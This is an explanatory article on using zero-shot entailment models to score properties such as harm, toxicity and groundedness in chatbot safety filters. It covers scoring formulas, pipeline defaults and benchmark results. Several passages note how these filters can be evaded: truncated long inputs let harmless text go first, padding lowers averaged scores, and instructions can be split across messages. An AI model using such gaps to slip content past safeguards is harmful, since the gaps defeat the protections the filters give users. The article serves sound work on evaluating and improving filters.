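# Using zero-shot entailment models to measure abstract properties of text

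## Entailment models and the idea of a measuring instrument

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one piece of text, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. The premise can imply the hypothesis (entailment), rule it out (contradiction), or do neither (neutral). An entailment model is trained on many labelled pairs of this kind. Engineers now also use these models to measure properties of text. They take some text as the premise, write a hypothesis such as "This text is harmful", and treat the model's output for entailment as a score of how harmful the text is.

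*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the three answers with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." "There are animals outdoors" follows from the premise. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true, so it is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts the premise, since dogs can't run and sit at the same time.

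### What "follows" means

Textual entailment is a looser standard than logical entailment. In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, who organised the first shared competition on the task, count a hypothesis as entailed if people would typically infer it, given ordinary background knowledge. Later definitions usually require that a human reader would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true", and *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* repeats this wording.

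In one pair from the PASCAL competition, the text mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. Strictly, the gunmen might only have wounded him, and he might have died the following year. The annotators still marked the pair as true because the inference was very probable. Their guidelines told them to avoid vague pairs, where an inference had some probability but not clearly a high one.

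The method works for abstract properties only because entailment is defined this loosely. Hardly any text logically entails "This text is harmful", but a typical reader may well infer it. However, readers disagree about harm far more than about whether dogs are animals, and many borderline cases of harm are the kind of vague pair that the guidelines excluded.

### Where the training pairs come from

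Bowman and colleagues built the Stanford corpus, SNLI, from photo captions. About 2,500 crowdworkers saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one definitely false (contradiction). This produced 570,152 pairs, split evenly among the three labels. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers chose a label without knowing which one the writer had intended, and a pair received a final label only if at least three of the five people agreed. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs. Agreement was also measured with Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. It was lowest for neutral, at 0.60, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

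Captions describe visible scenes, so they rarely involve belief, obligation or time. To address this, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, introduced MultiNLI, a set of 433,000 pairs whose premises come from ten genres, including telephone calls, government reports, travel guides and fiction. The writing procedure was much the same, and the rate of unanimity was again 58%. Some of the disagreements are understandable. For example, one annotator judged that "I am a lacto-vegetarian" entails "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", while the majority chose neutral.

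The MultiNLI instructions for non-fiction were to write sentences about "the situation or event in the line". A hypothesis like "This text is harmful" is about the text itself and its likely effects on people, so workers following those instructions would have had little reason to write one. A model trained on the resulting sentence pairs can still give a sensible answer, but it has to generalise.

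### From inference to classification

Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, turned entailment into a general method for sorting text. An ordinary classifier treats its labels as numbers and needs labelled examples of each one. Yin and colleagues wanted a zero-shot classifier, one that could apply labels for which it had been given no examples. They put each label into a sentence, using "this text is about ___" for topics, "this text expresses ___" for emotions, and "The people there need ___" for disaster reports. The text to classify was the premise, and the label applied if the model predicted that the text entailed the sentence.

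They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on MultiNLI and two other sets of inference data, then tested it on tasks it had never seen. Combining the three resulting models gave 45.7% accuracy on ten topics, where always naming the same topic gives 10%. On emotions, the combination scored 25.2 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, while always naming the most common emotion scored 5.9. On disaster situations, the corresponding scores were 38.0 and 11.0. The method therefore gets some information from the label, but it performed much worse than supervised training. A BERT classifier trained on labelled examples for half of the topics got 73% to 81% on that half, depending on which half it was.

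The pattern in these results is more useful than the scores themselves, which come from a small 2019 model and are mostly of historical interest. The model did well on labels like "water", "shelter" and "food" but badly on "evacuation", "infrastructure" and "regime change", which Yin and colleagues attributed to "their over-abstract meaning". They suggested that the easy labels are common words that a system can match to words in the text. Those labels were also more frequent in the data, so this explanation is uncertain. If it is right, entailment models will probably have trouble measuring harm or falsifiability, which are much more abstract than "evacuation".

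### Why engineers reuse them anyway

Entailment models are attractive mostly for practical reasons. Users don't have to collect labelled data, the models are small and cheap to run, and adding a category only requires typing its name. For example, LLM Guard is an open-source toolkit that checks the text going into and out of chatbots. Protect AI's *Ban Topics Scanner* page describes a filter in the toolkit that works on any topic an engineer supplies, and its example uses the single word "violence" and a threshold of 0.5. According to Hugging Face's *ONNX-converted models* page, one of the models behind the filter uses the entailment format directly, classifying a hypothesis as true or not true given a text. In Protect AI's benchmark, an optimised version took about 22 milliseconds per prompt on a graphics processor and 124 on an ordinary server.

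The classifier may not work well with every label, though. Protect AI refers users to its training data for a rough idea of which topics it can handle, and recommends trying longer wordings.

Development of the toolkit has stopped. Ben, in *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post by a competing vendor, says the code was archived on July 9, 2026, and Cankurt, in *LLM Guard*, dates the last release to May 2025. People were still installing it in 2026. Pepy.tech's *llm-guard* page counted about 270,000 downloads in thirty days, including automated ones. Other products use the same technique. A topic filter from Guardrails AI uses bart-large-mnli by default. That model was trained on MultiNLI, so sentences that crowdworkers wrote about travel guides and phone calls influence whether a chatbot's answer gets through. Cloudflare also offers zero-shot scoring of customer-defined topics, according to its *Unsafe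 and custom topic detection* page.

Langfuse's *Example*, a tutorial from a company that makes monitoring software, puts the Ban Topics scanner in front of a storytelling app for children. When someone asks for a story about "war crimes", the scanner gives the request 0.93 for "violence", and the app refuses to write the story. That's probably the right outcome, but the request only names a violent subject and contains no violence itself. The app's designers care whether the resulting story would be suitable for a child, and they use "violence" as a stand-in for that. A story about a bully being pushed into a pond might count as violent and still be fine, while one that teaches children to keep secrets from their parents might be much worse without counting as violent.

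### Constructs and scores

Psychologists have long worried about this kind of gap, because they can't directly observe most of what they want to measure. The property of interest, such as anxiety or intelligence, is the construct, and the number a test produces is the score. Psychologists have to infer the construct from the score, and that inference can be wrong even when the test runs flawlessly.

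*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of construct validity. It followed the work of an American Psychological Association committee that spent four years deciding what test-makers should investigate before publishing a test. The committee distinguished four types of validity, including construct validity, which applies to attributes that no single observable outcome defines. Test-makers therefore need many pieces of evidence to show that a test measures such an attribute. Samuel Messick later broadened the idea into an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from a score and the actions they base on it. On his view, validity belongs to a use of a test rather than to the test itself, so an entailment model could be valid for finding news stories about violence but not for protecting children.

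Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought this vocabulary into computer science in *Measurement and Fairness*, which separates construct reliability from construct validity. As *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises their framework, validity comes in degrees and depends on context, and there are seven kinds of evidence for it, such as a score's correlation with other measures of the same construct. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that construct validity still gets limited attention when people evaluate AI systems.

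Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, describe a common way of skipping the inference, which they call "measurement by renaming". A researcher computes the distance between two documents in a model's numerical representation of meaning and reports it as "novelty" or "creativity". The paper is about these representations rather than entailment models, but the temptation to skip the inference is arguably stronger with entailment models. The user types the construct's name into the hypothesis, so the score needs no renaming, and it is very natural to assume that the score measures that construct.

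### Reliability, validity and calibration

Suppose a company scores 1,000 messages for "harmful", and 100 of them are harmful by a definition everyone accepts. The company might want three separate things from the score.

Reliability is how consistent scores stay when something irrelevant changes. Psychologists usually check it by giving people the same test twice. Repeating the test reveals almost nothing about an entailment model, because the same model returns the same score for the same input, apart from rounding differences. A more informative check is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as replacing "This text is harmful" with an equivalent sentence, and see whether the scores stay the same. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of harm. Calibration is agreement between scores and frequencies. If the model is well calibrated,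 about 80% of the messages that score 0.8 are harmful.

A scorer can easily be reliable without being calibrated or measuring what it is meant to measure. For example, a scorer meant to measure harm might in effect count violent words. However the hypothesis was worded, it would give 0.95 to a historian's account of a massacre and 0.04 to a friendly message coaxing a teenager to meet a stranger. Its scores would be reliable, but they wouldn't measure harm, and they wouldn't be calibrated, since most messages scored at 0.95 would be history.

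A score can be perfectly calibrated and still measure a topic instead of harmfulness. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful, including 40 of the 200 that mention weapons and 40 of another 200 that mention medicines. With the hypothesis "This text is harmful", the scorer returns 0.20 for every weapons message and 0.075 for everything else. This is perfect calibration, because 40 of the 200 weapons messages (20%) and 60 of the other 800 messages (7.5%) are harmful. If "harmful" is changed to "dangerous" and the scorer then returns 0.20 for every medicines message and 0.075 for the rest, it is still perfectly calibrated. But the synonym has lowered the score of every weapons message from 0.20 to 0.075, because the score measures whether a message mentions weapons under the first wording and whether it mentions medicines under the second.

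A scorer can also be valid without being calibrated. If it ranks harmful messages above harmless ones but gives every message a score between 0.80 and 0.99, the ranking carries information about harm, but a threshold of 0.5 blocks everything. Validity is only partly independent of reliability. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* ties reliability to random error and validity to systematic error. A scorer could respond only to harm, apart from random variation each time the wording changes. Its average over twenty wordings would then be a decent measure of harm even though any single score was not. But random variation limits how valid a single score can be, because in classical test theory a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A reliability of 0.49, for example, caps the correlation at 0.7.

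### The basic accuracy figures

Most published results on these scorers are given as precision, recall, F1 or AUROC. If the company sets a threshold at which the scorer flags 150 of the 1,000 messages, and 75 of those are harmful, precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful (75 of 150, or 0.50). Recall is the share of harmful messages that the scorer flags (75 of 100, or 0.75). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, in this case 0.60. With several classes, macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 values for each class. AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every harmful message scores above every harmless one.

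Accuracy is a poor measure of a scorer when the property is rare. The scorer above gets 900 of 1,000 messages right, but so would a scorer that never flagged anything. AUROC avoids this problem, but it doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores and would not change if every score were halved. The perfectly calibrated weapons scorer has an AUROC of about 0.61, while the scorer with all its output above 0.80 could have an AUROC of 1.

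All of these figures are also computed on the assumption that the human labels are correct. In the example, everyone accepted one definition of harm, but you can't count on that in a real labelling project. If the people labelling the messages had treated violent vocabulary as harmful, the word-counting scorer would have had an excellent AUROC.

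## How a label is turned into a score

An entailment model outputs three raw numbers for each pair of texts, and the software around the model reduces them to one score between 0 and 1. Three formulas for this are common, and they can give very different results. In the example below, the same chatbot answer scores 0.21, 0.85 or 0.62 for "grounded", depending only on the formula.

### From a label to three raw numbers

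The text is the premise, and a template such as "This text is {}." turns the label "grounded" into the hypothesis "This text is grounded." Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a widely used open-source pipeline for this method, whose default template is "This example is {}."

The software then splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and joins them into one sequence with a marker at the boundary, which the model processes as a whole. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026), a comparison of zero-shot classification methods, groups entailment models under cross-encoders and contrasts them with embedding models, which turn the text and the label into separate lists of numbers and compare the lists. A cross-encoder can relate every word of the hypothesis to every word of the text, but it has to process the text again for each label, so checking a message against 20 labels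 takes 20 passes. Rerankers, which search engines use to sort results, often process two texts together as well, but they score how relevant one text is to the other, and a text can be highly relevant to a claim it contradicts.

The model's last layer outputs one number, called a logit, for each of the three classes. A logit can be positive or negative, and raising it makes its class more likely. We write e, n and c for the logits of entailment, neutral and contradiction. If the chatbot's answer gets e = 1.2, n = 2.5 and c = −0.5, the model predicts neutral because n is the highest, meaning that the text leaves open whether it is grounded.

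Models list the classes in different orders, which can cause scoring errors. The order is entailment, neutral, contradiction on Hugging Face's *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli* page, and contradiction, entailment, neutral on its *nli-deberta-v3-large* page. The pipeline finds the entailment class by its name in the model's settings, but it doesn't look up contradiction by name. It uses the first class as contradiction, or the last class if entailment comes first. This is correct for both of these models. If a model listed entailment, contradiction, neutral, the pipeline would compare entailment with neutral and give no warning.

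### Three formulas

All three formulas use the softmax function, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. The outputs are positive and sum to 1. The exponential is written exp to avoid confusion with the entailment logit.

The three-way score uses every class:

exp(e) / (exp(e) + exp(n) + exp(c)) = 3.32 / (3.32 + 12.18 + 0.61) = 0.21

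Neutral gets 0.76 and contradiction 0.04. The example code for DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli does this calculation. The model was trained on pairs that crowdworkers wrote and labelled, so the entailment score of 0.21 is best read as its estimate of the probability that such a worker would label this pair "entailment".

The neutral-dropped score leaves out one class:

exp(e) / (exp(e) + exp(c)) = 3.32 / (3.32 + 0.61) = 0.85

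This is the probability of entailment given that the answer isn't neutral. The model assigned a probability of only 24% to the answer not being neutral. Hugging Face's page for bart-large-mnli includes code for this formula, with a comment that describes the result as "the probability of the label being true", which is a much stronger reading than the formula supports.

The competing-label score compares the entailment logits of different hypotheses. For label i in a list of labels j, it is:

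exp(e_i) / (sum over all j of exp(e_j))

Suppose the rival hypothesis is "This text is invented" and its entailment logit is 0.7. The score for "grounded" is then 3.32 / (3.32 + 2.01) = 0.62. This is a probability that "grounded" is the right label, assuming exactly one of the two is right. The calculation leaves out the neutral and contradiction logits, so the two scores add up to 1 even when a text is neither grounded nor invented, such as a greeting.

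Comparing logits from different pairs also has a mathematical problem. Adding the same amount to all three logits of a pair leaves its three-way score unchanged, so the training objective doesn't fix their overall level. The competing-label score, however, depends on that level. If the logits for "This text is invented" are 0.7, −1.0 and −2.0, its three-way score is 0.80, compared with 0.21 for "grounded". Yet "grounded" has the higher competing-label score, 0.62 to 0.38. Trained models may well keep the level roughly constant across pairs, which would make such reversals rare.

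### Which formula the pipeline uses

In Hugging Face's pipeline, the multi_label setting determines how scores are calculated. It is off by default, and the documentation says that the scores for a text then sum to 1. When it is on, the pipeline treats the labels as independent and compares entailment with contradiction for each one, ignoring neutral. The code also uses this second method whenever there is only one label, regardless of the setting, because a label compared only with itself would always score 1.

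| Labels supplied | multi_label | Score returned by a three-class model | "Grounded" in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Off or on | Neutral-dropped | 0.85 |
| Several | Off (default) | Competing-label | 0.62 |
| Several | On | Neutral-dropped, for each label | 0.85 |

The pipeline never returns the three-way score of 0.21 for a three-class model. Anyone who wants it has to run the model directly.

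The exception for a single label can cause trouble in a safety filter. Suppose a filter bans the topic "violence" and blocks any message scoring 0.5 or more. If an engineer adds "gambling" and keeps the default setting, the two scores sum to 1, so at least one is always 0.5 or higher and the filter blocks every message. With ten banned topics, the failure would be less obvious. A message involving violence, gambling and drugs could pass the filter if its score were split among those three topics, with each below 0.5.

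An example in the documentation shows how much a label's score can depend on the other labels in the list. The text "I have a problem with my iphone that needs to be resolved asap!!" is scored against the labels "urgent", "not urgent", "phone", "tablet" and "computer". "Urgent" scores 0.504 and "phone" 0.479. Both labels are obviously correct, but the scores have to add up to 1. Removing "phone" from the list would raise the score for "urgent" to about 0.97 for the same message.

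Which mode to use depends on whether the labels exclude each other. In *Binary classification*, a discussion on a model's page, aarabil asked whether to detect texts about dogs with the single label "dogs" or with the pair "dogs" and "not dogs". The reply recommended the pair if every text must fall under one or the other, and the single label for picking out dog texts from a stream that could be about anything. Safety filters are usually in the second situation. The pair only works in practice if the model gives a sensible entailment logit to a negated hypothesis, even though every text is, strictly, either about dogs or not about dogs.

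### What happens to neutral

The three-way score and the neutral-dropped score are linked by a simple equation:

three-way score = (1 − probability of neutral) × neutral-dropped score

In the example, the three-way score is 0.24 × 0.85, or roughly 0.21. It falls to 0.02 if the neutral logit rises from 2.5 to 5, and rises to 0.77 if the neutral logit drops to −1. The neutral-dropped score is 0.85 in all three cases. A text that clearly supports the label therefore gets the same neutral-dropped score as one that has almost no bearing on it, as long as the entailment logit exceeds the contradiction logit by the same margin.

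Dropping the neutral class matters less for concrete labels. A report of a football match entails "This text is about sport", and a pasta recipe arguably contradicts it, so neutral often has a small share of the probability. With abstract labels, the text usually doesn't settle the question. A reader of "The new bridge will open in March" can't tell whether the sentence is grounded, so "neutral" is the correct answer under the ordinary rules of the task. Suppose the model gets this right and gives neutral 97%, entailment 2% and contradiction 1%. The score without neutral is 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would label the sentence as grounded because of a one-point difference between two classes with very low probabilities.

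Users have noticed that independent scores run high. In the forum thread *New pipeline for zero-shot text classification*, one user reported many scores above 0.9 for a list of custom tags. Someone replied that this sometimes happens because labels are hard to judge from their names alone. They recommended using competing labels where possible, and otherwise trying examples to find a threshold that works. Dropping the neutral class probably also contributes, because most irrelevant labels would otherwise fall into it.

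Dropping neutral can still be reasonable. If nearly every text is neutral with respect to "grounded", the three-way scores will all be close to zero, and no text will reach a threshold of 0.5. The difference between entailment and contradiction might still put the texts in a useful order, but this has to be tested for each label. Storing all three logits instead of only the final score is the easiest way to make both scores available later.

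### Two-class models

Another solution is to train a model without a separate neutral class. In *Building Efficient Universal Classifiers with Natural Language Inference*, Laurer, van Atteveldt and colleagues (2023) merged neutral and contradiction into one class, "not-entailment". The score is then the probability of entailment, and it is lower when the label is irrelevant to the text. If a two-class model assigned the same probabilities as the three-class model in the example, it would return 0.21 for "grounded" and 0.79 for not-entailment.

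Laurer and colleagues designed their models to work with Hugging Face's pipeline, which compares entailment with whichever other class is available, so an engineer can replace bart-large-mnli with one of them by changing a single line. The same call would then return something like 0.21 instead of 0.85, and any threshold chosen for the old model would need to be chosen again. The change doesn't help when labels compete with each other, because the pipeline still compares only their entailment logits.

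The models also differ in their training data. Laurer and colleagues started with about 885,000 pairs from five inference datasets. They left out SNLI, which was built from photo captions, because of known quality problems. They then added 28 classification datasets, on subjects such as sentiment, toxicity, bias, factuality and spam, to cover the kinds of label people use in practice. They read each dataset's paper or annotator instructions and turned every class into a plain sentence, such as "This app review text expresses positive sentiment". Each text then appeared twice in the training data, once with its correct sentence, labelled entailment, and once with a randomly chosen wrong one, labelled not-entailment.

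This second collection was capped at 500 texts per class and 5,000 per dataset, after an automatic check for mislabelled texts had removed about 17% of the material it covered. The remaining 51,731 texts made up about a tenth of the final training pairs, but adding them improved performance on tasks held out from training by 9.4% on average. On a few datasets, models trained on the mixture did worse than those trained on inference data alone.

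These models are no longer really zero-shot for a label such as "toxic", because they were trained on labelled examples of toxicity. This probably improves accuracy, but the score then partly reflects how the annotators of those datasets understood toxicity, even if the user means something else. A label with no counterpart among the 389 training classes still depends on generalisation. The wrong sentences in the added data were random, so many were presumably easy to reject, whereas telling a grounded answer from a plausible but unsupported one requires a much finer distinction.

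### Texts that are too long

Laurer and colleagues set a maximum input of 512 tokens (under 400 words of ordinary English), including the hypothesis. If an input is longer, Hugging Face's pipeline cuts only the premise, and the result doesn't show that anything was cut. A ten-page document therefore gets a score based on its first page. This biases the score towards whatever usually comes at the beginning, such as greetings, summaries and disclaimers, and lets anyone evade a filter by putting harmless text first.

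The usual alternative is to split the text into chunks, score each chunk and combine the results. The forum reply on long documents suggested only this general approach and said that no ideal solution existed. Each chunk needs a separate pass for each label, so 20 chunks and 10 labels require 200 passes.

Taking the maximum suits properties that a single passage can establish. One paragraph of instructions for making a weapon makes a document dangerous, whatever the rest contains. But the maximum rises with length. If the scorer wrongly flags 2% of harmless chunks and the errors are independent, it flags 10% of harmless five-chunk documents and 33% of harmless twenty-chunk documents. Errors in neighbouring chunks are likely to be correlated, so the real increase would be smaller. A threshold chosen on short messages will still be too low for long reports.

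The mean has the opposite bias. If one chunk of a twenty-chunk document scores 0.95 for harm and the others score 0.03, the mean is 0.08, so the document ranks below a harmless one whose chunks all score 0.10. Averaging makes sense for qualities that run through a whole text, such as a hostile tone, and it smooths out random errors. But it works poorly for finding a dangerous paragraph, and an attacker can lower the mean by adding harmless text.

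Neither rule suits "grounded" well. An answer with nine supported claims and one invented claim isn't fully grounded, which suggests taking the minimum score, but the minimum falls with length for the same reason that the maximum rises. The simplest version of SummaC, a method for checking summaries against their sources, combines two rules. It scores each summary sentence against its best-matching source sentence and then averages those scores.

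Short chunks resemble the model's training data, where most premises are about a sentence long, but they lose context. A paragraph from a court judgment that quotes a threat may look like a threat on its own, and dangerous instructions spread over six messages may look harmless in each one. Overlapping chunks help when a boundary falls in the middle of a passage, but combining the scores can't recover a meaning that wasn't present in any chunk.

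### Typed decision models

A typed decision model is another way to get a probability for a question about a text. It takes data and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer without generating text. TypeSafe AI released the first such model, Jev, in early access on September 15, 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a page about a conference talk. In the company's customer-support example, Jev estimates the probability that a customer is asking for a refund, while ordinary code checks whether the customer is eligible and applies the limit.

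*Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for these models, describes three types of question. A "choice" has up to 255 named options, a "score" uses an ordered scale of 2 to 10 levels, and a "noul" is a yes/no question. One test item is a support ticket from an angry customer who wants to change an email address but can still log in. The developer can ask which queue the ticket belongs in, whether the customer is angry, and what priority it should have from 0 to 4. The priority question includes a scoring rule, which gives this ticket one point each for requesting an action, for anger and for the customer's enterprise account, so the right answer is 3.

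Such a rule doesn't fit naturally into an entailment model, because the hypothesis is a plain statement. Sharma and colleagues tried bart-large-mnli on the tickets by putting each option's description into "This text is about {}." and normalising the scores across the options. The model assigned the correct queue to 77% of tickets but the correct priority to only 16%. Always assigning the most common priority would have been correct for 34%.

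Two other typed decision models have public weights. Laya, from Convai Innovations, is an encoder with 421 million parameters. This makes it fairly similar to the models used for entailment, but it has an output layer for decisions in place of the three inference classes. Jared Palmer's Kev adapts generative language models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and adds an output layer that selects one of the supplied options. Jev is closed, so outsiders can't inspect its formula.

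None of these models has a built-in neutral class. A yes/no question divides all the probability between yes and no, even if the text doesn't settle the matter, and a choice among competing labels likewise divides it all among them. Developers can add "none of the above" to a choice, but that doesn't always work. When Sharma and colleagues replaced the correct option with "none of the above", the Kev models almost always selected it, but Jev did only about half the time.

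In other respects, the typed models avoid some problems of entailment scoring. Sharma and colleagues asked whether a customer was angry both as a yes/no question and as a choice between two options, and every model gave nearly the same probabilities both ways. By contrast, the entailment score in the worked example changes from 0.85 to 0.62 when a second label is added. Jev also handled inputs of up to 30,000 tokens without losing accuracy, but Laya cuts long inputs without warning, as the entailment pipeline does.

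An entailment model's score for "grounded" is a by-product of its training, whereas TypeSafe AI advertises Jev's probabilities as calibrated for the question the developer asked. Laya and Kev both apply temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a stored constant to bring probabilities closer to observed frequencies. A buyer can check whether the probabilities are calibrated, and Sharma and colleagues found that no model they tested was calibrated across all their questions.

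## What the score responds to

Entailment models score some properties accurately and others barely better than chance. Most of the evidence comes from BTZSC, a benchmark of 22 English datasets on which Aarab tested 38 models, including 11 entailment models. The best entailment model, a 304-million-parameter version of DeBERTa-v3, averaged a macro F1 of 0.60. The best model overall, the reranker Qwen3-Reranker-8B, averaged 0.72 but is about 26 times larger. The reranker's 0.6-billion-parameter version scored 0.61, so much of the gap probably comes from size.

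### Accuracy by kind of property

The DeBERTa model scored 0.90 on sentiment, 0.50 on topic, 0.45 on intent and 0.42 on emotion. These averages exaggerate the differences, because the tasks have different numbers of classes. Most of the sentiment datasets have only two classes, positive and negative reviews, whereas one emotion dataset has 32 and one intent dataset has 77.

Comparing only the two-class datasets removes this problem. Mean recall is the best measure here. It averages the model's accuracy on texts that have the property and its accuracy on texts that don't, so chance is 0.5 however rare the property is. DeBERTa's mean recall was between 0.84 and 0.98 on the five two-class sentiment datasets. It was 0.85 for obscene comments, 0.77 for threats, 0.74 for insults, and about 0.64 for both offensive and sexist posts. It was 0.52 for whether a summary agrees with its article, and none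 of the 38 models scored above 0.60 on that task. Sentiment is therefore easier even when the number of classes is the same.

Toxicity is the property that matters most for safety filters, and Aarab's appendix gives results for six toxicity datasets. The table shows macro F1 for bart-large-mnli, the DeBERTa model, and Mistral-Nemo, a general language model with 12 billion parameters.

| Property | bart-large-mnli | Best entailment model overall | Mistral-Nemo |
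|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Toxic in any way | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Insult | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Offensive | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Threat | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Sexist | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.81 |

The figure of 0.08 for threats may be so low because bart-large-mnli called nearly every comment a threat. Aarab also reports the model's accuracy (0.08), mean recall (0.52) and mean precision (0.52), which are consistent with this explanation if about 4% of the comments are threats.

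By the same arithmetic, the DeBERTa model caught almost all the threats but also flagged about 45% of the other comments, so only about one flagged comment in twelve was a threat. A rule that never flagged anything would get a macro F1 of about 0.49, higher than DeBERTa's 0.44, even though it would be useless as a filter and DeBERTa's scores carry some information about threats. A stricter threshold might remove many of the false alarms, but Aarab's figures don't show how many.

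The model with the best average score may not be the best at detecting a particular property. An entailment model built on BERT-large, which came out in 2018, averaged only 0.53 across the benchmark but beat DeBERTa on threats (0.55) and sexism (0.58).

### Labels that follow from a rule

People labelled the texts in these toxicity datasets, so some apparent errors may be disagreements about what counts as an insult. The datasets are also public, so some models may have seen them during pretraining. Typedbench avoids both problems. Sharma and colleagues wrote seven programs that generate new test items and compute each label from a stated rule.

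Each program starts with templates tagged with the relevant facts, such as whether a customer has money at stake. It fills in names, amounts and dates, varies the style, and then applies the rule to the tags. One item is an email from "Contoso Cloud" that says the reader's password expires today. It gives the brand's real domain as contoso.com, but the sender's address uses contoso-cloud-login.net. An email counts as phishing if it meets any of five conditions, and this one meets three: the domains don't match, it asks the reader to reset a password, and it sets a deadline within 24 hours.

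To check that the texts contain enough information, Sharma and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on separate items from the same programs. It answered every question about the tickets and emails correctly. Missing information therefore can't explain other models' errors on these questions, though the result also suggests that text from templates is easier to learn than real correspondence.

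The zero-shot results for bart-large-mnli were mixed. The table compares its accuracy with always giving the most common answer, hand-written keyword rules, and a small embedding model that picks the option most similar to the text.

| Question | Commonest answer | Keyword rules | Embedding model | bart-large-mnli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which queue a ticket belongs in | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
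| How urgent an email claims to be | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Whether a customer is angry | 0.71 | not given | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Whether an email is phishing | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| What kind of attack it is | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| What priority a ticket has | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The urgency result is the best evidence here that entailment training helps. The model has to connect "expires today" with a description of a short deadline, which is the kind of inference people make in the training data. The embedding model, which only measures similarity, did worse than always giving the most common answer.

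On anger, bart-large-mnli got the same score as it would have by always giving the rarer answer, and on phishing it scored at chance. The wording of the hypotheses may partly explain these results. For yes/no questions, Sharma and colleagues used the question followed by "yes" or "no", which is nothing like the plain statements in the training data. A plain statement such as "The customer is angry" might have worked much better.

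The awkward hypotheses can't explain all of the low scores. The question about the kind of attack used ordinary descriptions of the options, and the model still did no better than always giving the most common answer. Keyword rules got 90% on the same question, so the wording of the emails contained enough information to answer it in most cases. The low score on priority is less informative, because that question requires adding up points.

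### Shortcuts in the training data

Researchers have known since about 2018 that entailment models rely partly on shortcuts, surface features that happen to correlate with the right answer in the training data. As a result, the models can do well on tests without working out whether one sentence follows from another.

One shortcut is to predict entailment because the premise and hypothesis share words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. In half of them, the hypothesis doesn't follow. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor". McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, and all four predicted entailment almost every time. On the pairs where this was wrong, their accuracy was below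 10% in most cases, while guessing would give 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

The training data contained few examples that could correct these failures. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs in MultiNLI where the overlap shortcut gives the right answer and only 261 where it fails. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could get them right with another shortcut. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data made the failures less severe.

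The HANS results don't apply directly to scoring, because a hypothesis like "This text is violent" rarely shares all its words with the text. Usually only the label, "violent", can match. If that overlap still affects the score, texts that use the word "violent", such as film reviews and crime statistics, will score higher than texts that describe a beating in other words.

Another shortcut is to use the hypothesis alone. Gururangan and colleagues, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), trained a simple classifier on only the hypotheses, represented as words and word pairs, and it still classified a large part of the SNLI and MultiNLI test sets correctly. This works because of how crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. For example, given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote a neutral hypothesis by inventing a motive, that she is selling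 them to help provide for her family. If many workers do this, a stated purpose becomes a clue that the answer is "neutral", regardless of the premise.

The problem is widespread. Poliak and colleagues tried the same approach on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). On six of them, their models did better than always giving the most common answer, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019). *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports a more recent test on SNLI, in which ELECTRA-Small scored 61.6% with the hypothesis alone, compared with 89.4% with both sentences and 33.3% by chance.

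A scorer uses the same hypothesis for every text, so a cue in the hypothesis will tend to push all the scores in the same direction. With a single label, this may leave the texts' ranking mostly intact but make a threshold like 0.5 meaningless. With competing labels, it can favour one label over another on every text. Negated labels are an obvious risk, since words like "never" are associated with the contradiction label in MultiNLI.

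### Tests of newer models

Most of these results come from models that few people would choose today. Recent tests only partly show whether newer models have the same weaknesses.

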